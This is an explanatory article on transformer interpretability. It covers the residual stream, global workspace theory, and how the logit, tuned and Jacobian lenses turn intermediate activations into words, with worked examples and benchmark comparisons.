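# Finding the intermediate layers where transformers combine and share information

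## What does it mean for a layer to bring information together?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Text enters at the bottom of a stack of layers, often several dozen, and a prediction comes out at the top. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of these networks, have reported that the early layers mostly register the words of the input and the last few mostly encode the next word of the output. Layers in the middle seem to hold conclusions that the model has computed but not written out, in a form that many later computations can use.

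*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes an ambitious version of this claim about Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal vectors into ranked lists of words. Judging the claim requires defining "combining" and "sharing" more precisely, and those definitions depend on how a transformer is built.

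### From text to prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps one vector, called the residual stream, whose length is the same at every layer. Before the first layer, this list of numbers encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

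Gurnee and colleagues use the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", whose correct continuation is 8. Most people get there by thinking of a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a model takes the same route, "spider" is an intermediate concept that must be represented somewhere between the bottom and top layers. But training could instead have produced a direct association from "legs" and "webs" to 8, so we need to test which route the model uses.

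Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), one head adds the following vector to the residual stream at position *i*:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation that arrives at position *j* from the layer below (leaving aside a rescaling step), and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The shares add up to one. The head computes them for each text by scoring how well a "query" vector from position *i* matches a "key" vector from position *j*. Where a head fetches from therefore depends on the text, but it always applies the same matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, fixed by training, to what it fetches. At "is", one head might fetch from "legs" and another from "webs".

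The sum includes only positions up to *i*. In the example, "webs" comes after "legs", so the residual stream at "legs" never contains anything about webs, however many layers process it. No position before "spins" contains information that points to "spider".

The second part of the layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a "feed-forward network" in many papers. It applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Instead, it combines information already at a position into something new. For example, if a position contains one vector for "animal" and another for "spins webs", an MLP block could produce a vector for "spider".

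Writing $a_\ell$ for what the heads of layer $\ell$ add and $m_\ell$ for what its MLP block adds, the whole computation at one position is a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. For the spider prompt, the model computes these probabilities from the final activation at "is", so all the information it needs to predict the next word must have reached that position by the end of the last layer.

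This picture, centred on the residual stream, goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states it in a strict form, in which the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. This means that whatever a later layer gets from an earlier one must pass through an activation that a researcher can record.

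Terms accumulate in the stream's sum, but a later component can cancel an earlier contribution by writing its negative. The additive structure therefore doesn't guarantee that the stream preserves information as depth increases, although *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it does. Whether a concept persists from one layer to the next has to be measured.

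Models differ in their number of layers, so Gurnee and colleagues give depth as a percentage, from L0 to L100. They report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, roughly four points apart, which limits how precisely anyone can locate a boundary. GPT-3 has 96 layers, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), so L38 in a model of that size would be at about layer 36. The same percentage may not correspond to the same stage of processing in different models.

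### Pooling and broadcast

Pooling means gathering information from several token positions or components into one activation. Broadcast means making one representation available to many later components or positions. Each can happen along two axes, because information in a transformer moves up through the layers at a single position and forward from earlier positions to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues describe these axes as the transformer's two time dimensions.

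In the spider prompt, attention heads at "webs" can fetch information from "animal" and "spins", so a single activation contains information from three positions. This is pooling across token positions. Pooling across depth requires no fetching, because the activation at L50 is already the sum of everything the layers below have written at that position. An MLP block there can therefore respond to the combination of a vector from one layer and a vector from a higher one.

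Suppose that "spider" has entered the residual stream at "webs". Every later layer at that position can read it, which is broadcast across depth. One layer might use it to retrieve a leg count, and another to retrieve the fact that spiders are arachnids. Later heads at "is" and at any position after it can also read "spider", which is broadcast across token positions. A head reads the residual stream only as the previous layer left it, so a "spider" that first appears at layer 60 cannot reach "is" before layer 61.

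The residual stream makes its entire contents available to every later layer, so in the weakest sense a transformer broadcasts everything it computes, including low-level bookkeeping such as the length of a line of text. But each component's trained weights make it respond strongly to some directions in the stream and hardly at all to others. For example, *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, describes features that earlier layers write into subspaces of only a few dimensions, from which later layers read them. Such a channel shows that layers communicate, but not that a large part of the network uses the information. A broadcast claim is therefore worth testing only if it is comparative, meaning that many more later components respond to the representation than to an ordinary one.

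The architecture alone gives some reason to look for this in the middle layers. A concept that draws on several words cannot form until attention heads have combined information from those words, and if it forms in the last layer, no later layer can use it. A model can get around this limit only by writing a result out as text, which it then processes as new tokens starting from the first layer. This reasoning does not show whether the middle band has sharp boundaries or where they would be.

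### Readable, used, broadcast

Saying that a middle layer "holds" the concept of a spider can mean that the information is readable, used, or broadcast there. It is readable if an observer with a suitable tool can recover it from the layer's activation. It is used if changing it at that layer would change what the model does later. It is broadcast if many later components or positions receive it. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to present evidence for one as if it supported another.

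Information can be readable at a layer even though no later layer uses it. In an invented example, a model with 100 layers receives the prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Oslo is". At the last position, layer 30 writes "Norway" into the residual stream, and the MLP block of layer 40 reads it and writes "krone". No component above layer 40 responds to "Norway" or cancels it, so it is still readable at layer 60. Replacing "Norway" with "Japan" at layer 35 changes the answer to "yen", but the same replacement at layer 60 leaves the answer at "krone".

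Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the study by Gurnee and colleagues, compares such information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The comparison fits, though in the Norway case the same concept affects the model's computation at one depth and only tracks it at another.

The successful edit at layer 35 shows that the model uses the concept, but it doesn't settle whether the concept is broadcast, since a single MLP block used it. Evidence for broadcast would be that the same "Norway" vector feeds other computations, such as those about the country's language or continent, or that the weights of many later components respond to it. Broadcast doesn't guarantee use either, because a component can respond to a vector and produce output that doesn't affect the answer.

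Failed edits can also mislead. Suppose a slightly different model has a second copy of "Norway" at the position of "Oslo", and heads above layer 60 read it from there. The edit at the last position might still fail, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model was no longer using the concept.

### The theory behind the vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues take their predictions, and much of their language, from global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes some of its information widely available. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later tied it to particular networks of neurons. According to Dehaene's 2026 Collège de France lecture, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces,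 which work in parallel and can do so unconsciously. Only one coalition of processors at a time gets its output into a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the others. The workspace carries only a few items at a time, according to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* (2023). In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) describe entry into the workspace as an "ignition", in which one subset of workspace neurons suddenly becomes active together while inhibition suppresses the rest. They report that brain recordings from trials with and without conscious perception diverge about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.

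Applied to a language model, this theory is about function. Evidence for it, including any measurement of which layers share information, could not settle whether the model experiences anything. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, report and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Dehaene holds that people experience global availability as a conscious state. Mashour and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of the distinction remains hotly debated. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their models experience anything.

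The analogy also has functional gaps. In the brain, ignition depends on feedback from later areas to earlier ones, and a transformer has no such feedback within a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues add that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors. The theory does predict that the shared representations are few at any one time, that unusually many components read them, and that they appear suddenly at some depth. These predictions would be worth testing in a language model even if the theory turned out to be wrong about brains. The second may be easier to make precise in a transformer than in a brain. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (2020) describes the workspace as integrating and broadcasting information, much the same pair as pooling and broadcast, but objects that the formal meaning of "broadcasting" is somewhat unclear. In a transformer,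 researchers can at least inspect the weights and measure how strongly each component responds to a given vector.

### Choosing layers in practice

People who monitor or edit a model have to choose layers, and a bad choice can fail without warning. A monitor that reads too early a layer may find nothing because the concept has not formed yet, while one that reads near the last layer may find only the next word. An edit made after the layers that use the concept, like the one at layer 60 in the Norway case, changes nothing, which can easily lead people to conclude, wrongly, that the concept never mattered.

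To study how Claude models write about experience, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the content that their lens makes readable. They did this only in L38–54 because suppressing it in later ranges tended to make the responses incoherent. In another task, they found that actively avoiding mentioning a concept required its representation in earlier layers, while naming the concept required its representation in later ones. The right layers can therefore depend on what the model is doing with a concept as well as on the concept itself.

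A concept may also be represented differently at different layers. The vector for "spider" at layer 40, for example, could differ from the one at layer 80. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that a direction found at one layer can be treated as a direction for the whole residual stream, since all components share that stream. But sharing the stream doesn't guarantee that every layer encodes a concept the same way. Gurnee and colleagues report that a lens that assumes the same coordinates at every layer gives uninterpretable results in the earlier ones.

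## How does a lens turn an intermediate activation into words?

The lens that assumes the same coordinates at every layer is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It needs no fitting. It applies the model's own final step, rescaling and unembedding, to an activation from an intermediate layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

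Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling step. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually look at the few most probable tokens.

This can work because the final activation equals $h_\ell$ plus everything that later layers add, and the logit lens leaves out those additions. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on Hugging Face, explains that the lens therefore shows what the model would predict if every later layer contributed nothing. The approximation is good near the top of the stack, where little remains to be added, but worse in lower layers, where the missing additions are large and the coordinates may also differ from those of the final layer.

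The article's test of the lens used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers shown, the top tokens were possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

### Training a translator

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the activation through a translator that they train separately for each layer:

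$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

This map is affine, meaning that it multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. According to the documentation for the accompanying software, *Tuned Lens*, the lens uses an affine map because representations may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next. The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the vector $b_\ell$ can undo a shift.

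Training the lens requires only ordinary text. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

This objective rewards the translator for correct predictions, however it arrives at them. Suppose an early activation in the spider prompt represents only that the question is about an animal's legs. The translator could do quite well by favouring 4, a common answer to such questions, even if nothing in the activation represents 4. Gurnee and colleagues call the objective correlational and find that the tuned lens tends to show the model's eventual output instead of the intermediate concept.

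### What a Jacobian measures

The J-lens also puts a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but the matrix comes from measuring how the model responds to small changes. If a function $f$ turns one vector into another, its Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes when input coordinate $j$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. For a small change $\delta$,

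$$f(h + \delta) \approx f(h) + J\,\delta$$

The approximation is called first-order because it ignores curvature. It gets more accurate as $\delta$ shrinks. It holds over a smaller range where the function curves strongly (Yan, Ding et al., 2026, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*).

In a transformer, the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ describes how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final activation at position $t'$. The change can affect position $t$ and later positions, but not earlier ones. Multiplying the Jacobian by the unembedding gives the approximate effect on every token's score at $t'$, ignoring the rescaling.

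Each later layer adds its output to the residual stream. So when $t'$ and $t$ are the same position, this Jacobian is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, plus a term for how the later layers' outputs change with the activation. Dropping the second term turns the J-lens into the logit lens.

The identity part can be large. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the notes to a set of lenses on Hugging Face, compares the Jacobian of an open model with that of an untrained copy with random weights. The rows of the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of 0.51, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Subtracting the identity part reduced this to 0.008. Two lenses can therefore look alike because they share the identity part, regardless of what either model learned.

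### Why one prompt is not enough

According to Gurnee and colleagues, a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the concept's particular use in the current text. In the spider prompt, later layers use "spider" to retrieve a leg count, so slightly strengthening "spider" might raise the score of "8". The same change might raise "cobweb" in a story about a haunted house and "man" in a review of a superhero film. If it also raises "spider" in all three texts, a general-purpose lens should keep that effect.

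The J-lens therefore uses the average Jacobian for each layer, taken over positions and over a large sample of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Each prompt's Jacobian equals this average plus a deviation specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts mostly cancels the deviations, and if the prompts are independent, the remaining error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of prompts.

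Averaging over texts cannot remove an effect that most of them share. If strengthening "spider" raised the score of "web" in nearly every context, "web" would appear in the readings whenever the model represented a spider. A reader could not tell from the readings alone whether the model had also represented a web.

Including later positions matters because models often retrieve facts before they use them. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A model typically retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The effect appears in the slope from the activation at "Jordan" to the scores at "of", four positions later.

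On the Gemma prompt about spinning webs, the J-lens showed "Spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens showed "spider".

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an invented model whose activations have only two coordinates and whose vocabulary has two tokens. Its unembedding gives "red" the vector (1, 0) and "spider" the vector (0, 1), so the final layer reads "red" from the first coordinate and "spider" from the second. At an intermediate layer the activation is $h = (1,\ 0.2)$. Two prompts have these Jacobians from that layer to the last, with their average on the right:

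$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0\\ 1.0 & 0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.2\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad J = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.9 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens score for "spider" is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1.0$, and the score for "red" is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The rescaling and the softmax would change these numbers but not their order.

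| Matrix applied to $h$ before the unembedding | Score for "red" | Score for "spider" |
|---|---|---|
| None (logit lens) | 1 | 0.2 |
| First prompt's Jacobian | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| Second prompt's Jacobian | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Average Jacobian (J-lens) | 0.12 | 1.0 |

The logit lens gives "red" because the first coordinate of $h$ is large and the final layer uses that coordinate for "red". At the intermediate layer, however, raising the first coordinate mainly makes the model more likely to produce "spider". This holds for both prompts, so the average has a large entry of 0.9.

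The top right entry is 0 for one prompt and 0.2 for the other. Averaging the two prompts only reduces the 0.2 to 0.1. Averaging over 1,000 prompts would reduce it to 0.0002 if the entry were 0 for all the others.

### Slopes and correlations

The J-lens and the tuned lens both replace the later layers with a fixed linear map (plus a constant, for the tuned lens), but they obtain the map differently. The tuned lens uses regression, which, according to the invited review, captures what usually occurs together. When a model represents basketball halfway through its layers, it will often have computed associated concepts by the last layer, and a regression from one to the other would include them. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change. According to the review, such a change is too small to trigger that further processing.

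That seems only partly right. A small change still passes through every MLP neuron that is already active, and its effect depends on the neuron's slope at that point. If the model is partway through turning "spider" into 8, the Jacobian for that prompt can include that step. Averaging over unrelated texts helps remove the step at least as much as keeping the change small does.

Yan and colleagues complicate the contrast further. They treat the average of the final activations at present and later positions as a function $f$ of the intermediate activation $h$. Integration by parts turns the average slope of $f$ into a correlation:

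$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^\top\big], \qquad s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the activations. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$, and the right-hand side becomes

$$\text{Cov}\big(f(h),\,h\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

This is the slope that least-squares regression would find. For Gaussian activations, then, the average Jacobian and the best linear fit are the same matrix, so choosing between "causal" and "correlational" would make no difference.

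Real models depart from these assumptions in at least two ways, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge when they use the same identity for a related lens. Activations are not Gaussian, and a model's output depends on more than one activation. The second departure may matter more. A model's final activation at "is" also depends on what it stored at "animal" and "webs", which will be correlated with the activation under study. Regression attributes some of that influence to the activation under study, whereas a Jacobian holds the other inputs fixed. The tuned lens also has a different target, since it is trained to match the model's prediction at the current position only.

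Yan and colleagues measured the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations at each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Both errors fell as the source layer approached the output, as one would expect if a single matrix stands in for fewer nonlinear layers.

### Computing the matrix

Gurnee and colleagues fit their default lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's pretraining data. They process each sequence as follows:

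1. Run the model forward and store the activation at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate of the target activation and add up its values over all token positions.
3. Run one backward pass. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of this sum with respect to every coordinate of every earlier activation.
4. At each layer, average these slopes over the source positions. The result is one row of that layer's Jacobian.
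5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other coordinate, which fills in the remaining rows.

Averaging the finished matrices over all sequences then gives $J_\ell$ for each layer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) notes that summing over target positions in step 2 doesn't include effects on earlier text, because those terms are automatically zero.

Fitting the matrix takes a lot of compute because it requires many backward passes. Olmo 3 7B has activations with 4,096 coordinates, so 1,000 sequences require about 4.1 million backward passes, although software can run many at once. After that, a reading needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, followed by the usual unembedding. *U-Space* (2026), which uses average Jacobians to study uncertainty, notes that the matrix is specific to one checkpoint but does not depend on the task. A lab would have to refit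 it after further training, but could use it on any prompt until then.

The displayed formula differs slightly from the pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues publish, which sums over target positions instead of averaging over them. The documentation of their code, *jacobian-lens*, confirms that the program sums over targets and then averages over sources. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the sum in its formula.

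Summing and averaging can give different lenses, depending on what "average" means. If every pair of source and target positions counts equally and all sequences have the same length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the rescaling step cancels. But if the average is taken over each source position's own targets first, a token near the end of a sequence, with only a few targets after it, counts as much as one near the start with more than a hundred. Summing gives the earlier token more weight. Anyone reproducing the published lenses should therefore use the sum.

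The choice of which positions to leave out is also easy to get wrong. Wang and Reid report that the reference procedure leaves out the first 16 positions and the last one. The Olmo notes skip only the first four, and explain that the last should be left out because its only target is itself, so it adds something close to the identity matrix.

Sensible output words are weak evidence that a lens is implemented correctly. Those notes describe four wrong attempts before one matched a published lens, and all four gave plausible results. One mistake was to record the activation entering a block instead of the one leaving it. The cosine similarity with the published lens was still 0.96, so the difference looked like noise.

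### Changing the recipe

For the default Claude Sonnet 4.5 lens, Gurnee and colleagues measure slopes up to the penultimate layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. They suggest that the last block may specialise in calibrating the next-token prediction and contain less meaning. Wang and Reid target the last block, so two lenses with the same name may have different targets.

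Gurnee and colleagues also tried several changes to what the Jacobian includes:

- **Frozen attention patterns.** A small change to an activation can alter where later heads fetch from, as well as what they fetch. This variant holds the attention shares fixed and measures only the second effect.
- **Present-only targets.** Only the effect on the same position's output counts, which makes the lens resemble the logit lens.
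- **Future-only targets.** Only the effect on strictly later positions counts, which isolates what the activation makes available to the rest of the text.
- **The median.** Slopes from different prompts are sometimes extreme, so the median of each matrix entry might be more reliable than the mean.

Gurnee and colleagues report fairly consistent results across the recipes they tested. Using the mean and targeting the penultimate layer recovered intermediate concepts slightly better, and freezing attention patterns could make the resulting directions affect the output more strongly. The invited review puts more weight on one difference in these results. In its interpretation, single-position lenses are only mildly better than the logit lens, and most of the J-lens's advantage comes from including future tokens. The review adds that when Gurnee and colleagues inspected readings by eye, they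 still found single-position lenses better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

The amount of text used to fit the J-lens matters little. With 10 prompts, it already beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5, and more prompts helped modestly. According to the code's documentation, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens. In Olmo 3 7B, lenses fitted on two separate samples of 25 documents had a cosine similarity of 0.987. One likely reason is that a single 128-token sequence contains more than 8,000 pairs of source and target positions, though these pairs are far from independent.

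Yan and colleagues measured the "energy" of each pair of positions, defined as the squared size of its Jacobian, and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The average Jacobian therefore mostly reflects a minority of strong connections.

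In work they describe as still in progress, Yan and colleagues report that using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the highest energy significantly improves the recovery of intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues had found no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first several tokens or positions followed by a non-alphanumeric token. The two findings are compatible because neither of those filters selects positions by how strongly they affect the output.

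### Linear maps for one input or one relation

A model can also be linearised for a single prompt, without averaging. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this with one matrix for each input token. Together, the matrices reproduce the model's final activation with a relative error of about one in a million when using standard 32-bit numbers.

Multiplying an ordinary Jacobian by the input does not generally give the function's output. For example, the slope of $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6, and $6 \times 3 = 18$, but $f(3) = 9$. If we instead write the function as $x \times x$ and freeze one factor at 3, we get the linear function $3x$, which gives exactly 9 at $x = 3$. However, this frozen version gets small changes wrong. It predicts that moving from 3 to 3.01 adds 0.03, whereas the ordinary slope correctly predicts about 0.06.

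Golden freezes the corresponding factors in a transformer: the divisor in each rescaling step, the nonlinear part of each MLP block, and the attention shares. The remaining computation is linear in the input. The matrices hold only for the sequence that produced them, so he has to recompute them for each new sequence. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the main output directions of its matrices translate into words such as "most" and "one".

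Golden's matrices preserve everything particular to one prompt, which the J-lens's average Jacobian is meant to discard. According to the invited review, the J-lens finds the variables a model stores but not how the model computes them. Golden replies in a comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that a per-input Jacobian can capture exactly that computation, one input at a time. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also applies Jacobians to single inputs, to measure how much each input token influences a prediction or the model's confidence in it.

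The method of Hernandez et al. has an intermediate level of generality. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it uses Jacobians to derive a separate linear map for each relation between a subject and an object. The map for "plays instrument", for example, turns a representation of Miles Davis into one of a trumpet. Such a map would not help to read an arbitrary activation, because someone first has to choose the relation. But it would contain a step from one concept to another, such as from "spider" to 8, that the J-lens is supposed to average away.

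### From lens vectors to the J-space

The J-lens multiplies an activation first by $J_\ell$, then by $W_U$, so we can combine the two into one matrix, $W_U J_\ell$, with a row for each token. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation. In the two-dimensional example, the vector for "red" is (0.1, 0.1) and the vector for "spider" is (0.9, 0.5). Someone interested in only one concept can compute just that concept's inner product.

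Murphy and Brostow write the J-lens vector for token $t$ as $v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding with the fixed parts of the rescaling folded in. They describe it as the direction in which a small step at layer $\ell$ most increases the token's score. This makes J-lens vectors useful for editing activations as well as reading them.

"Most" depends on how we measure the length of a step, though. Murphy and Brostow show that one could stretch a layer's coordinates and adjust the later layers to match without changing what the model does. A given change would have the same effect on a token's score, and the same inner products with the J-lens vectors, but the angles between those vectors would differ. So the geometry of the vectors, unlike the inner products, depends partly on the coordinates in which training happened to leave the model.

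A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. These vectors typically span the whole activation space, so every activation is a weighted sum of them, even one that records only the length of a line of text. Describing an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other activation.

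The two-token example already shows the problem. The activation $h = (1,\ 0.2)$ is exactly $-8$ times the vector for "red" plus 2 times the vector for "spider":

$$-8\,(0.1,\ 0.1) + 2\,(0.9,\ 0.5) = (1,\ 0.2)$$

Minus eight units of "red" is hard to interpret as a description of what the model represents. Adding a third token would also make the description ambiguous, because infinitely many combinations would then give the same activation.

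Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only weighted sums of a small number $k$ of J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They define the J-space as the set of all such sums. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set, and its non-J-space component is the remainder.

In the example with $k = 1$, the nearest point uses "spider" with a weight of about 0.94. The J-space component is roughly (0.85, 0.47), which leaves a remainder of (0.15, −0.27). Allowing both tokens changes nothing, because the best non-negative weight for "red" is zero. The fit is this close largely because the example has only two dimensions. In Claude, the J-space component typically accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations.

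The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens. Each cone is the set of non-negative combinations of those tokens' vectors. The J-space is not a vector space, because adding two of its members can produce a vector that needs up to $2k$ tokens and so falls outside it. Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" more loosely, for the whole arrangement of J-lens vectors, so results about one definition may not hold for the other.

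Gurnee and colleagues' formal definition has a related ambiguity. They require non-negative combinations in the text, but their formula uses ordinary spans and projections, which would allow the −8 in the example.

Finding the nearest point exactly would require checking every possible set of $k$ tokens, which is infeasible for a real vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues instead approximate it with gradient pursuit. This algorithm picks the J-lens vector that best matches the activation, adjusts the weights, and subtracts the result from the activation. It then picks the vector that best matches what remains, repeating until it has chosen $k$ vectors.

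Gradient pursuit tends to give a less repetitive set of concepts than a list of the $k$ highest scores. "Spider" and "spiders" probably have similar J-lens vectors, so both could rank near the top of that list. Once gradient pursuit has subtracted one of them, little remains for the other to explain.

The choice of $k$ is partly a matter of judgement. To estimate how many vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a vector from a comparable random set would. This count varies with the text, with a median of about 25 in the middle band. They typically set $k$ no higher than that median, and use 16 in some experiments. The number of active vectors may differ from the number of ideas, because a model may use several vectors together to represent one broader concept.

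Each J-lens vector corresponds to a single token, so a word that the model splits into several tokens has no vector of its own. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' transcripts, the concept of blackmail appeared in the readings only as fragments such as "black". Their template lens partly solves this problem. To build it, they collect passages that stop just before a chosen word would appear, average the activations at the end of those passages, subtract the average for other words, and correct for how activations normally vary. The result would approximate a J-lens vector if activations were Gaussian, by an identity that Yan and colleagues also use. With the template lens, "blackmail" appeared as a whole word, but the readings sometimes skip to the answer in early layers, much as the tuned lens's do.

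## Which lens recovers the steps between question and answer?

Gurnee and colleagues tested how well the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens show the steps between question and answer. They used six families of prompts: multihop, multilingual, order of operations, poetry, association and typo. Every prompt requires the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. Each intermediate is a single-token word, and the researchers looked for it at one chosen token position in the prompt.

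Pass@$k$ is the fraction of intermediates that a lens recovers, meaning that they rank among its top $k$ tokens in at least one layer. If a lens's best ranks for four intermediates are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, its pass@1 is 25%, pass@10 is 50%, pass@100 is 75% and pass@1000 is 100%.

To get a single number, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and take the area under the curve. They scale it so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$, an intermediate with best rank $r$ contributes

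$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

or nothing if $r$ is greater than $K$. The score is the average contribution. With $K = 1{,}000$, the four intermediates in the example contribute 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the lens scores 0.5.

Because the score uses the logarithm of the rank, moving an intermediate from rank 10 to rank 1 counts as much as moving it from rank 1,000 to rank 100. The score uses only the best layer, so it doesn't measure across how many layers an intermediate stays visible, or whether someone who didn't already know it would pick it out. A lens that repeats one word at every layer also gets fewer different guesses than a lens whose readings change from layer to layer.

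The J-lens scored highest in all six families, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. The J-lens's margin over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association prompts but substantial in the other four families. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those families the lens reads the activation at a full stop or a newline, where the next token carries little information, so a lens that favours the next token is unlikely to find the intermediate.

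### Noise in early layers, answers too soon

One multihop prompt has the answer "red", and the model has to identify Mars on the way. The three lenses give different accounts of the same activations:

| Lens | Top readings as depth increases |
|---|---|
| J-lens | "color" in the early part of the middle band, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below L58, then "Mars" and "red" |
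| Tuned lens | "red" from L38 onward |

The logit lens misses the first step because it cannot read the layers where that step appears. On a mental-arithmetic prompt, both lenses showed "nine" and "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. The lenses differed most on a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, where the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts and the logit lens gave mostly noise. Below the middle band, the J-lens is noisy too.

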